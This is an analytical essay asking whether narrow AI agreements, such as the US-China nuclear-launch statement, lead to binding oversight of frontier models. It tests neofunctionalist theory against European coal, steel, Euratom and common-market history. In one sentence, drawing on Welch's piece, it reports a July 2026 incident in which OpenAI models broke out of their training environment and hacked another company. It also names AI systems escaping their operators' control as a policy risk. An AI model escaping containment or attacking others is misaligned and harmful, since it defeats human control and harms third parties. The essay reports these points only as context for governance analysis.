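# Does narrow, sectoral AI governance spill over into broader control of frontier AI?

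## What would count as spillover from a narrow AI agreement?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks, so the same model might write software, translate a contract and answer questions about viruses. Frontier AI has no fixed boundary. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written jointly by Chinese and foreign researchers and companies, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for a model's size or training computation. Under that definition, the boundary moves as models improve and as people give them new tools and permissions.

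No worldwide treaty gives anyone authority over frontier AI models. Governments have so far agreed on smaller things, and many people who work on the problem expect larger agreements to grow out of these. Political scientists call this spillover, a term from the study of European integration. Whether AI agreements spill over depends a good deal on how spillover is defined. AI declarations, dialogues and panels have multiplied since 2023, so with a loose definition, one could find spillover almost anywhere.

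### A rule for a use, and oversight of a model

In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). This rule covers one use of AI, and a government complies as long as a person gives the order. Its companies could still train models of any size, skip every safety test and release the models for anyone to download. An inspector could check compliance by studying the chain of command, without inspecting data centres.

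Oversight of a general-purpose model begins with the developer. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) sketch such a regime for the United Kingdom, which might apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic). However customers used the model, the developer would have to keep the risks to society tolerable, guard the model against theft, and give regulators the information they need. Developers can change a model's training data or teach it to refuse dangerous requests, which users mostly cannot do. Ritchie and colleagues compare this with medicine and aviation. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, but the doctor must still prescribe it properly. Similarly, an aircraft maker must meet design standards, but the airline must still maintain the plane.

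Some scholars think model-level rules are a mistake. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends regulating applications and impacts instead, because the many applications of a general-purpose model share no purpose that a regulator could target. They share only technical properties, such as size and computing power, which do not correspond to any particular harmful application. If that is right, a narrow AI agreement that never widens has not failed. But whether governments should want general-purpose oversight is a separate question from whether narrow agreements lead to it.

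### The narrow-first claim

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished from Forbes in July 2026, states the expectation of spillover plainly. It argues that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. They begin by reducing a few practical risks, and "the architecture grows from there". The article cites the regimes for disease surveillance, nuclear safety and civil aviation as precedents, and argues that governance of frontier AI can develop in the same way.

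The article identifies four dangers in policy documents from Washington to Abu Dhabi: AI-driven cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that escape their operators' control. To address them, it proposes a computing threshold of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations, tests before release, and a duty to report serious incidents within about 72 hours. The scheme comes from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank that launched a proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks in Geneva the same week. According to the ICT4Peace Foundation, Martin Müller, the head of another Geneva organisation, spoke at the launch about finding common denominators and then building on them towards a global agreement.

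This is thin evidence. The article covers all three precedents in one sentence and doesn't explain why any of the regimes grew. It also promises that its thresholds will be used only against the four dangers and that the scheme will not become centralised global regulation. This promise reassures wary governments, but it conflicts with the precedents, which encourage ambitious governments by suggesting that the scheme would grow. A government that joined because of the promise would have good grounds for resisting any growth.

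"Narrow" is also ambiguous here, because an agreement can be narrow in the dangers it addresses or in the systems it governs. The proposed compact addresses a narrow set of dangers, but it would already govern frontier models, since a computing threshold combined with tests before release applies to a general-purpose model whatever its eventual use. An agreement on nuclear launch is narrow in both senses and would have to expand much further to reach broad control of frontier AI.

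In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding of Cambridge propose a milder version. Countries would cooperate on AI in agriculture, education, healthcare, environmental monitoring and cybersecurity, then apply what works to "more challenging domains". Their evidence is a thematic analysis of 714 policy documents from the United Nations, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. It supports the view that these organisations have compatible concerns, but it does not show that an agreement on a subject like agriculture or education has ever helped bring about one on an issue where the parties were rivals.

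### Why diplomats like a small start

Narrow agreements are attractive partly because they can involve fewer parties. Two nuclear powers can agree on a rule about nuclear launch between themselves, whereas a rule for frontier models needs at least every state with a leading developer, and in practice the developers as well. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?* starts from the difficulty of global cooperation and considers which issues justify the effort. It favours issues where harm crosses borders, where companies could escape to jurisdictions with weaker rules, where some states lack the capacity to govern, or where national systems have to work together.

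Shared interests are also easier to find when the subject is narrow. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire is deeply sceptical of Beijing's good faith, yet accepts that a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen would threaten both China and the United States. Greminger (2026), the GCSP's director, says in *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks* that a common perception of threat may be enough for even strategic rivals to cooperate, and points out that states with very different world views have recently agreed on a UN cybercrime convention and an ocean treaty.

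In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that proposals for AI arms control often target specific, well-defined capabilities, partly because broad bans on software are so hard to verify. But narrow commitments can also lack verification, as the 2024 statement on nuclear launch did.

All of this explains why narrow agreements are easier to reach, but it doesn't show that they widen. If two governments sign an agreement because it covers a small subject and requires little sacrifice, that is weak evidence of what they would accept when the sacrifice is large. McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, considers the launch rule sensible but not a template for agreements that would constrain China's development of AI. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class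 of one" and sees no other military capability where the two governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

### Scope and level of authority

An agreement can grow in scope, which is the range of issues it covers, or in its level of authority, which is how far it can bind its members, inspect them or decide for them. Its scope grows if, for example, the parties to a rule on nuclear launch later add AI-assisted cyberattacks. If the parties to a hotline agreement for reporting AI accidents later allow inspectors into a data centre, the agreement has gained authority, even though it still covers only accidents.

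An agreement's scope and its means of enforcement need not grow together. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. The dialogue's subject is very broad, but Lonergan notes that neither arrangement includes any means of enforcement or verification. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would leave out such powers on principle. They can imagine the bilateral talks becoming a global institution, but one that stays "rigidly non-regulatory".

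A measure can also be narrow but forceful, at least inside one country. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. In response, Anthropic withdrew Fable from public availability altogether.

Advocates of starting small often leave it unclear whether they expect an agreement to cover more topics or to gain more authority. Governments give up almost nothing by adding topics to an agenda, but granting authority limits their freedom of action. Growth in scope is therefore weak evidence that growth in authority will follow.

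### The three-part test

A later arrangement counts as spillover from a narrow AI agreement into general-purpose oversight if it meets three conditions:

1. It covers general-purpose models, and applies to a model because of its general capability, whatever anyone uses it for.
2. It carries real authority. It can bind, inspect or decide in at least one matter where a member might have preferred otherwise.
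3. The earlier, narrower agreement helped to cause it.

Extending the launch rule to conventional missiles would be a notable achievement, but it would not meet the first condition because it would add one more use to the list. Most AI dialogues easily meet the first condition but not the second.

The second condition is also relevant to how much authority the narrow agreement had. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that neither Biden's commitment nor Xi's depended on the other's. Each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. On that reading, the statement had almost no authority to extend to broader AI governance.

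Under this test, talks may be a first step toward spillover, but only a binding arrangement counts as spillover. Some will find this too strict, because talks can build trust, and MacCarthy and Schonander themselves allow that red lines might follow once there is enough of it.

The third condition, that the earlier agreement helped to cause the later arrangement, is the hardest to judge. The earlier agreement need not have been the only cause or even the main one, but without it the later arrangement would have to have come noticeably later, in a weaker form, or not at all. No one can rerun history to check this (a limitation that Hatz also finds in the nuclear literature), so the evidence has to be indirect. Good evidence would include a new body that takes over the old one's staff and procedures, or governments that drop an objection after watching the first agreement work. Similar wording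 is weak evidence. China's account of the September 2026 summit includes the line that "AI must be kept under human control", which echoes the 2024 statement, but diplomats reuse agreed phrases whether or not the earlier text changed anyone's mind.

### The common-cause problem

The main risk in applying the third condition is overlooking a common cause. A shock, such as an accident or a startling new model, can frighten governments into a narrow agreement quickly and a broader one later. Anyone looking only at the dates would wrongly conclude that the narrow agreement led to the broader one.

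In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline between their capitals and, within weeks, on a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The hotline was a small technical measure that probably did not lead to the treaty, even though it came first. McGuire attributes both to the Cuban Missile Crisis of the previous October and says that nuclear negotiations between the two countries had produced nothing of substance before then. McGuire probably overstates the crisis's role a little, since test-ban talks had been under way since 1958.

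In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for restarting US-China talks on AI risk. China confirmed in May that the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue, and the American order restricting Mythos and its sibling followed in June. The same family of models prompted both the dialogue and the order; the dialogue did not cause the order. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, from the German Marshall Fund, lists several more shocks over the summer, including a July incident in which OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked another company. If a binding agreement appears in 2027, any of these shocks could be among its causes.

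A common cause can look very much like spillover. In an invented set of 1,000 cases where states might govern a technology, 200 involve a shock. Shocks make both narrow and broad agreements much more likely, but a narrow agreement has no effect on the chance of a broad one.

| Situation | Cases | Cases with a later broad agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shock, narrow agreement first | 160 | 64 (40%) |
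| Shock, no narrow agreement | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| No shock, narrow agreement first | 80 | 2 (2.5%) |
| No shock, no narrow agreement | 720 | 18 (2.5%) |

If we ignored the shocks, we would find broad agreements in 66 of the 240 cases with a narrow one (27.5%) and in 34 of the other 760 (about 4.5%). Narrow agreements would seem to make broad ones six times as likely, even though they have no effect here. The remedy is to compare cases with and without a narrow agreement separately among those that had a shock and those that didn't. A list of regimes that began small and grew doesn't allow this comparison, because it leaves out narrow agreements that stayed narrow and broad ones that had no narrow predecessor.

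Sometimes there is evidence for both spillover and an outside shock, as in Britain. From 2018 the government's position was that existing regulators should deal with AI at the point of use. By the end of 2023 it had set up an AI Safety Institute to study the most advanced models, and in 2024 a new government promised binding rules for their developers. Ritchie and colleagues attribute much of this change to a shock, the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022. But they also note that the government's 2021 strategy had listed problems with the sector-by-sector approach, including contradictory rules and overlapping mandates, and had promised to consider rules that cut across sectors. So the narrow approach was already creating some pressure for broader rules before the shock. The promised law had still not appeared when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025, so that pressure had not produced binding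 authority over developers.

A shock does not always rule out spillover. Welch wants Washington and Beijing to build channels now because they will need them once the risks become harder to ignore. On this view, the narrow agreement does little until the next shock, when officials who already know each other and have a working procedure can get further than strangers could. That would satisfy the third condition and raise the 40% in the table's first row above the 40% in the second.

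## What does neofunctionalism predict, and under what conditions?

The idea that cooperation on small tasks leads to cooperation on larger ones is older than the European Union. In *A Working Peace System* (1943), David Mitrany proposed that governments hand over practical problems, one at a time, to specialised international organisations run by experts. Each organisation's task would determine its shape, so governments wouldn't need to agree on a constitution first, and cooperation could extend beyond a single region. Under this theory, called functionalism, people who benefited would slowly shift their loyalty to these organisations, which would make further cooperation easier. *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (Schmitter, 2002) describes the expected end point as a global polity that commands more loyalty than national governments do.

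Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, thought the earlier theory of functionalism left out the politics. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he studied the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries had pooled control of two industries, and described an "expansive logic of sector integration". His theory, neofunctionalism, predicts that once governments run one sector jointly, problems in that sector push them to run connected sectors jointly too. Companies, unions and politicians support this when it serves their own interests, and few of them need to want a united Europe.

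Haas at first believed the process was more or less automatic, and expected a European political community within about a dozen years. He and his colleagues had given up predicting an end state by the early 1960s (Niemann and Schmitter, *Neofunctionalism*, 2009). Early writers used "spillover" both for the fact of further integration and for the force behind it (Niemann and Schmitter 2009). Later writers distinguished functional, political and cultivated spillover as separate forces.

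### How one sector leads to the next

Functional spillover begins when governments find that they can't reach a goal with the powers they have pooled. In Haas's example, joint control of coal and steel would achieve little if national transport policies kept raw materials from moving smoothly.

Niemann and Schmitter give a later example. In the 1980s European governments set out to complete a single market with free movement of people. They were unlikely to give up checks at their shared borders without checks on new arrivals at the outer ones, so they needed a common visa policy. They also needed a common approach to asylum, because one country's lenient rules could undermine a neighbour's strict ones. A trade project had led to cooperation on visas, asylum and policing.

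The practical case for this was weaker than governments believed. Europe's borders had always been porous, so removing the checks made less difference than many people assumed. But it was enough that officials accepted the connection, because functional pressure only works through people who find it convincing. People are most likely to be convinced when they care a great deal about the original goal and see a tight link between it and the next sector.

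Governments can also anticipate spillover and refuse the first step. In treaty negotiations in 1996 and 1997, several governments saw advantages in giving the European Community power over trade in services. Some feared that the European Commission, the Community's executive, would then use this power to regulate services inside their countries, and the proposal failed. Advocates who publicly predict that a narrow AI agreement will expand give wary governments the same reason to stay out.

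Functional pressure also depends on how many agreements already exist. With *n* issue areas there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so four areas have six possible links and eight have 28. Many of these links will be trivial, but the pressure is probably weakest at the start, when there is one narrow agreement and no others to link it to.

Political spillover comes from interest groups and officials. A steel company that used to lobby its own ministry starts lobbying the common institution, which now makes the decisions. If the company benefits, it asks for more integration. Haas concentrated on groups outside government, while Leon Lindberg, the other leading early neofunctionalist, looked at civil servants. Thousands of them sat on European committees, where they got to know their counterparts and got used to seeking joint solutions.

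Niemann and Schmitter find that interest groups push for wider integration when the gains are large and easy to see and the groups have had time to learn how the institution works. Big manufacturers backed the single market because one set of rules was plainly better for them than twelve. Few businesses campaigned for Community power over trade in services, partly because the rules were so complicated that companies couldn't tell what they stood to gain. Committees of officials also need time to work well, and they struggle if the members distrust one another or the subject becomes a political fight.

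Cultivated spillover comes from the staff of the common institution, who want a bigger role for it and are well placed to arrange one. In ordinary diplomacy, the least willing government limits what can be agreed. Haas thought a skilled mediator could do better by "upgrading common interests", which meant assembling a package in which each government gives way on one issue and gains on another. Such packages tend to bring in neighbouring issues, so the institution's scope grows. This worked for the European Commission when it was united and had the backing of a powerful member state or strong interest groups. In the negotiations over services, it was divided, overreached and achieved very little. Schmitter concedes that the Commission acted as an activist only sporadically, and that much depended on who its president was.

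These forces are most effective together. A practical problem gives governments a reason to widen an agreement, interest groups and officials push for the change, and the staff offer a proposal. If there is only the practical problem, governments may just live with it.

### Seven outcomes

Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas, had studied two struggling trade groups in Latin America and did not believe that integration was automatic. Schmitter (1970), in *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration*, treated it as a series of decisions. Every so often a crisis or a disappointing result makes the members reconsider their institution's scope and level of authority, each of which can grow, shrink or stay the same. Stumpf (2010), in *The further development of Neofunctionalism until the early 1970s*, a seminar presentation, sets out his definitions of the seven possible responses, which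 fit on a grid:

| | Authority shrinks | Authority stays the same | Authority grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope grows | Muddling about | Spill-around | Spillover |
| Scope stays the same | (no name) | Encapsulation | Build-up |
| Scope shrinks | Spill-back | (no name) | Retrenchment |

In spill-around, governments add subjects without giving anyone more power over them, often by setting up a separate specialised body for each one. In build-up, the institution gets more power but must stay within its original field. In retrenchment, governments take some subjects away from the institution but decide the rest more jointly than before. When governments muddle about, they let officials discuss more subjects but give them less power to settle any of them. In spill-back, the institution loses both subjects and power, although Schmitter later used the term for any withdrawal from earlier commitments,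 which would cover the two unnamed cells. In encapsulation, the members make only marginal changes.

The grid describes what happened to an agreement but not why, so the causal condition in the three-part test has to be checked separately.

Schmitter thought encapsulation was the most likely response to any given crisis, mostly because people become comfortable with the organisation as it is. Its members reach a reasonable division of the benefits. Its clients are satisfied with the service and don't want to risk it for something larger and less certain. Its small staff become attached to their procedures, and outsiders get used to the arrangement. Schmitter estimated there are hundreds, if not thousands, of such organisations. They are often useful, but they leave the system of sovereign states largely unchanged.

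Schmitter makes an exception for institutions that get through their first few crises and begin to change how businesses, interest groups and officials behave. He expects spillover to become the most likely response at that point, but he expects most international organisations never to reach that stage.

One of his hypotheses is that agreements expand when they are partly failing. Governments that are satisfied with their share of the benefits have no reason to reopen an agreement. If they are moderately dissatisfied, they may try to fix it by adding subjects or giving the institution more power. If they are very dissatisfied, they pull out. Turobov, Coyle and Harding's proposal to begin with AI in fields like agriculture and then apply what works to harder ones rests on the common but opposite assumption that governance expands when it succeeds.

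### Conditions, and what rivals would lack

Neofunctionalists based their theory on Western Europe after the Second World War. At first they took much about that setting for granted, and they saw how unusual it had been only when they applied the theory elsewhere. The table lists the main conditions for spillover and compares them with those of a global AI agreement that included both the United States and China.

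| Condition | Why it matters | Global AI agreement between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralist members, where groups can organise freely and across borders | Companies, unions and professions create the demand for more integration | Missing in China, and therefore between China and the United States |
| Economically developed members with varied economies | There are many connected sectors, and many gains to trade in a package | Met by the two leading powers, but not by many other states |
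| A permissive public | Leaders can make technical deals without a public fight | Doubtful, since AI affects jobs, schools and national security |
| An institution with its own staff | Someone has to draft proposals and broker packages | Governments would have to create one |
| Security handled elsewhere | Members can bargain over welfare without worrying about survival | Missing, because security is a large part of the subject |

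The last condition may be the most serious. NATO handled Western Europe's external security, so the Community could concentrate on trade and industry. Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005) report in *Transformations in World Politics* that Haas thought an organisation's success depended partly on whether its task could be separated from national power and status. He found that cooperation on United Nations peacekeeping, which can't be separated from them, had decayed over time.

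However, Ruggie and colleagues say that other political systems can have working equivalents of Western pluralism. Chinese ministries, AI companies and scientists have their own interests, and some might gain from a wider agreement, but they seem less likely to join American companies in openly campaigning for a stronger international inspectorate. The functional links between sectors could also be tighter in AI than any in coal and steel, because one general-purpose model may be able to both write malware and help design a pathogen.

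So an AI agreement between rivals might come under strong functional pressure but have very few people in a position to act on it. The theory would then predict encapsulation, or spill-around if the governments wanted to show progress without committing to much. An agreement among allied democracies would meet more of the conditions, but it would leave out China, which most advocates of international oversight want to include.

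### Haas's own tests and doubts

In *International Integration*, Haas (1961) asked whether integration techniques developed in Europe could work in other regions or at the United Nations. He concluded that integration elsewhere, if it continued at all, would follow its own impulses and would not demonstrate a universal law.

In *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), Haas tested the theory on a worldwide body, the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets standards for working conditions. The ILO was a fairly favorable case for the theory because it had a permanent staff and more than 40 years of history, and employers and unions took part in its decisions alongside governments. Haas coded its conventions over that whole period and found few of the effects his theory predicted.

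In their introduction to the reissue of *Beyond the nation state*, Ruggie and three colleagues (2008) say that the ILO developed a meaningful body of labour law. But governments, employers and unions lacked a common ideology and interests, so they could agree on little more than neutral technical services, and the staff had limited room to lead. An institution's staff and organised interest groups are therefore not enough to produce spillover, even on a subject much less sensitive than frontier AI.

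Haas then lost confidence in the theory even for Europe, and in the 1970s he declared it obsolescent. Ruggie and colleagues mainly blame Charles de Gaulle, the French president who paralysed the Community in 1965 and 1966 and halted the Commission's gradual growth in power. Neofunctionalism revived along with integration in the mid-1980s. In an introduction he finished a few weeks before he died in 2003, Haas judged the tradition "no longer obsolescent".

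These reversals followed the news from Brussels fairly closely, and they expose a weakness in the theory, which is that Haas never specified how long spillover should take. Whenever an agreement stalls, supporters can call it a pause and critics can call the theory refuted. Anyone who wants to test the theory has to choose a time limit in advance.

By 1980 Haas was asking the more modest question of how negotiators come to treat separate issues as connected. *Why Collaborate?* distinguished three kinds of issue linkage. Tactical linkage joins unrelated issues to gain bargaining power. For example, China might accept visits to its data centres in return for access to American chips. Fragmented linkage holds a coalition together when its members share a broad goal but are unsure how to reach it. Substantive linkage rests on shared knowledge about cause and effect. It would arise if Chinese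 and American government scientists concluded that rules against AI-designed pathogens couldn't work without testing general-purpose models.

Haas hoped that discussing these categories would "make people pause and think", as Ruggie and colleagues quote him, and he did not offer them as laws. They are still useful here because they give investigators something to look for, in place of an assumed automatic pressure. A tactical link is likely to last only as long as the bargain behind it, whereas a substantive link can survive a change of bargain if governments accept the science. Haas was clear that knowledge has no effect unless governments acknowledge it.

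### When the public takes an interest

Neofunctionalists disagreed about whether public controversy helps integration. Haas thought that issues had to stay out of party politics to spill over, whereas Schmitter expected controversy to draw in more people and eventually help integration. Schmitter later admitted that controversy had taken longer to arrive than he expected and had then hindered integration more than it helped.

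Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks made this the centre of a rival theory in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2008). For decades most Europeans paid little attention to integration, and leaders could make deals among themselves. By the 1990s those deals covered currencies, borders and citizenship. Many voters saw them as a threat to their national identity, political parties began to compete for these voters, and referendums gave them a direct say. Governments could no longer agree to whatever solved the practical problem, because they might lose votes at home. Hooghe and Marks call this a move from "permissive consensus" to "constraining dissensus".

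On this account, even strong functional pressure can fail to produce further integration. Spillover may even undermine itself, because each extension brings integration closer to subjects that ordinary people care about.

This argument transfers only partly to AI. Hooghe and Marks were writing about European democracies, where voters were often more sceptical of integration than their leaders. With AI, the public might want more control than governments do. But a voter can favour strict rules for AI companies and still object to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre. Public pressure could therefore strengthen national regulation while making it harder for governments to grant authority to an international body.

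### Predictions to check against cases

Neofunctionalism has become flexible enough to accommodate almost any outcome after the fact. It is more useful as a set of predictions that a case could contradict:

1. Most narrow agreements will stay within their original limits. If most of them grow in both scope and authority within, say, 20 years, Schmitter was too pessimistic.

2. Trouble will come before growth. Officials should be complaining that they can't achieve the original goal without covering something else. Schmitter accepts that if an organisation's role changes without any earlier rise in tension, the functional explanation fails.

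3. An agreement will spread first to the subjects most closely connected to it. If governments instead add whatever is easiest to agree on, political convenience is a better explanation.

4. Scope will grow more often than authority. Schmitter thinks that spill-around is particularly easy because there are always plenty of uncontroversial subjects available. He expects build-up mainly where a competent organisation already exists and developments in its field affect the members strongly but unequally.

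5. Moderately dissatisfied members will seek to expand an agreement, and satisfied ones will leave it alone. Severe grievances will lead to withdrawal, typically by a single country whose exit halts the whole process.

6. Agreements with an independent staff and organised supporters in several countries will widen more often than agreements without them. The ILO suggests that this effect could be small where the members' basic aims conflict.

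7. Expansion will slow once it becomes an issue in national elections, even if the practical case for it is getting stronger. This is the postfunctionalist prediction. A case where public controversy pushed governments to give an international body more authority would count against it.

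## Did coal and steel lead to the common market?

Haas built neofunctionalism on the history of the European Coal and Steel Community, whose founding treaty France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed in April 1951. Six years later the same six countries agreed on a common market in almost everything. Niemann and Schmitter recount that early neofunctionalists saw this as spillover from coal and steel. Although the dates fit the theory, much of what happened between them does not.

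### From coal and steel to Rome

The 1951 treaty gave an independent executive, the High Authority, powers over prices, production and competition in coal and steel. Its first president was Jean Monnet, the French planner who had devised the scheme.

A much more ambitious project, the European Defence Community, was already under way. It would have put French, West German and other troops into a common army. The French government proposed it in October 1950 in response to American pressure to rearm West Germany, before anyone had signed the coal and steel treaty, so it was hardly spillover. The French National Assembly rejected it in August 1954. According to the historian Loth, in *60 Years ago*, the dispute turned one group against supranational bodies in general, meaning bodies that can overrule their member governments, and any French majority needed that group's support.

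The High Authority then tried to expand, just as the theory predicts. Coal was closely linked to other fuels, and the prices of coal and steel depended heavily on transport costs. In December 1954 the Community's parliamentary assembly backed extending its powers to gas, electricity, nuclear energy and transport. Monnet also wanted a special organisation for nuclear energy, and in April 1955 the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, put these ideas to the other governments.

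The response was poor. The French government liked the nuclear plan but was vague about the rest. Jan Willem Beyen, the Dutch foreign minister, objected to integrating one sector at a time. He argued that this helped the chosen sector at the expense of consumers and the rest of the economy, and would more likely produce cartels than higher productivity. He wanted a customs union, in which members abolish tariffs on each other's goods and charge outsiders a common tariff. He had been pressing for this since 1952, when the Coal and Steel Community had barely begun work.

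The common market started partly as an objection to sectoral integration. When Monnet drafted a compromise that contained both plans, Beyen insisted on removing its reference to the Coal and Steel Community. The six foreign ministers met at Messina in June 1955 and could agree only to have experts study the options. The experts, chaired by Spaak, considered simply expanding the Coal and Steel Community but rejected the idea as unachievable and to some extent undesirable.

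Both plans survived because different governments wanted different things. The French government wanted the nuclear community and feared that a common market would expose weak industries to competition. The West German government had little interest in the nuclear community and would accept it only together with the common market. Neither plan required the other, so this was tactical linkage in Haas's later terms.

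Even this bargain nearly failed. Talks broke down in October 1956, largely over a French demand for a shorter working week across the Community. On 6 November the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, was in Paris with the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, as American and Soviet pressure forced France and Britain to abandon their attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal. The two leaders accepted without further discussion a compromise their officials had just drafted. The six signed both treaties in Rome on 25 March 1957, and the French National Assembly approved them in July by 342 votes to 239.

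### Two treaties, one signing

The two Rome treaties allow an unusually fair comparison of sectoral and general integration, because the same governments signed both on the same day, after the same shocks. One created the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which covered a single sector, and the other created the European Economic Community (EEC), which covered trade in general.

Many people expected more from Euratom. Monnet thought nuclear energy was a promising place to start because it was obviously important and no country yet had an established industry that would resist. Similar reasoning would favour an early agreement on almost any new technology, including AI. Mollet's government hoped to pass the Euratom treaty first and use that success to win the French public over to the common market. His foreign minister, Christian Pineau, later called Euratom "the smokescreen behind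 which the Common Market had hidden itself". According to a paper held by Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy, the founders held the functionalist belief that political integration would be more likely if governments had to collaborate on nuclear technology.

Negotiators had weakened Euratom before it opened. They dropped a proposed fund that would have directed the growth of the nuclear industry. Adenauer agreed that Euratom would have no control over military uses, and Mollet agreed that members could buy nuclear fuel elsewhere if Euratom couldn't supply enough on proper terms. France badly wanted a joint plant for enriching uranium, but the plan failed, partly because the United States didn't want to help France build a bomb.

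Euratom's results were disappointing. In the late 1960s the six member states spent about $800 million a year on civil nuclear research, according to *The Commission's White Paper* (1997) from CVCE, a Luxembourg archive on European integration. Less than 12% went to Euratom's programme, and most of the rest went to uncoordinated national programmes. For 1969 the ministers could agree only on a stopgap, which CVCE puts at 120 million francs for joint research and another 120 million for projects that France refused to join. *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom* describes how Euratom eventually gave up on a common commercial reactor and concentrated on research such as nuclear fusion. Meanwhile, the EEC completed its customs union ahead of schedule and set up a common agricultural policy.

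Several things probably explain the difference:

- **Weapons and prestige.** France insisted on its right to build nuclear weapons, and its partners did not want to pay for them. Each nuclear power also favoured its own technology. French reactors ran on natural uranium, which France had, whereas the American design that eventually won used enriched uranium (CVCE describes the rivalry).

- **Fewer possible trades.** In the EEC negotiations France obtained a promise of a common farm market and a $581 million investment fund for overseas territories, while West German manufacturers gained customers. Euratom had less to offer a government that disliked its choice of reactor.

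- **The kind of work.** Euratom had to spend money, and each government demanded a "fair return" on its contribution. As a result, Euratom's research centre ended up in four countries, according to CVCE's *Die Gründe für das Scheitern*. The EEC also relied on national contributions, but cutting tariffs doesn't require a large budget.

- **A problem that faded.** In May 1957 three experts appointed by the six warned of growing dependence on Middle Eastern oil and recommended nuclear power stations to replace those burning coal and oil. CVCE's *The failure of Euratom* summarises their report. Within two years oil was abundant and cheap, so the case for hurrying was much weaker.

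All this counts against a simple rule of starting with one sector. Euratom was narrow, technical and fashionable, but governments still found it harder to run than a common market because its subject was too close to national security. A narrow agreement on AI could easily have the same problem. But this is only one pair of cases, and the treaties differed in subject as well as breadth. Nuclear cooperation might also have stalled inside a broad treaty, and a narrow agreement on a less sensitive product might have done better.

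### The crises of 1959 and 1965

The Coal and Steel Community began during a shortage of coal, but by the late 1950s cheap American coal and imported oil had produced a glut. Unsold stocks grew, mines closed and miners lost their jobs. Under the treaty, the High Authority could set production quotas and restrict imports if it declared a "manifest crisis", but it needed the approval of the council of national ministers.

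On 14 May 1959 the council rejected the plan. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted in favour, according to a report of the meeting from CVCE (1997), but the three larger members blocked it. Ludwig Erhard, the West German economics minister, preferred national tariffs to quotas, and Italy wanted to keep buying American coal. The French complained that production cuts would mean "exporting unemployment into France", as Time's *Western Europe Old Habits* reported.

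The French minister who chaired the meeting denied that the council was trying to take away the High Authority's powers. This was formally true because the treaty didn't change, but in practice the High Authority could not use its emergency powers when it needed them. It fell back on piecemeal measures, such as aid for unemployed miners and help with closing the worst Belgian pits. From 1960 it also argued for a common energy market, but it had no means of creating one, as CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* explains.

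This is an awkward case for neofunctionalism. The functional argument for widening was about as strong as it could be, because nobody could manage coal properly while ignoring oil. An independent staff was also there to make the argument. But the governments disagreed about who should bear the costs, and each turned to national measures. In Schmitter's terms this was encapsulation, with some loss of authority in practice.

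The EEC had its own crisis in 1965. France wanted secure funding for the common agricultural policy. The European Commission offered this in a package that would also give the Community its own revenue and the European Parliament more say over the budget. The package was a clear attempt at cultivated spillover, and President de Gaulle rejected it. He also disliked the move to more majority voting, due in January 1966. French ministers stopped attending the council in July 1965, and the dispute became known as the "empty chair" crisis.

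France returned in January 1966 after the Luxembourg Compromise. The governments agreed to seek unanimity whenever a member's very important interests were at stake, and France recorded its view that talks must then continue until everyone agreed. For most of the next two decades this worked as an informal veto. The crisis therefore limited the EEC's authority without reducing its scope. The customs union went ahead, which suggests members valued the common market enough to continue it while they fought over who should control it.

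### Moravcsik and Milward's explanation

The historian Alan Milward and the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik think governments integrated because it suited their economic interests, and that coal and steel contributed little. In *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy*, Moravcsik (2005) sets out this theory, called liberal intergovernmentalism, in three steps. First, changes in the world economy shape what producers want, and therefore what governments want. Second, governments bargain, and the outcome reflects their relative power. Third, they delegate some decisions to common institutions so that each can trust the others to keep the bargain.

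The important change in the 1950s was that industrial countries increasingly sold manufactured goods to each other. Previously, they had mostly exchanged these goods for raw materials from poorer countries. The shift made tariffs between neighbours more costly. Most of it happened before the EEC had finished cutting tariffs, so the EEC was not its underlying cause. The Coal and Steel Community was not an obvious cause either, since it covered only two industries.

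Moravcsik argues that the details also contradict Haas. Integration made no progress in nuclear energy and transport, which were closely connected to coal and steel, while the common market flourished. The EEC's institutions were also less centralised than those of the Coal and Steel Community. Haas avoided this problem by counting any movement towards integration as supranational.

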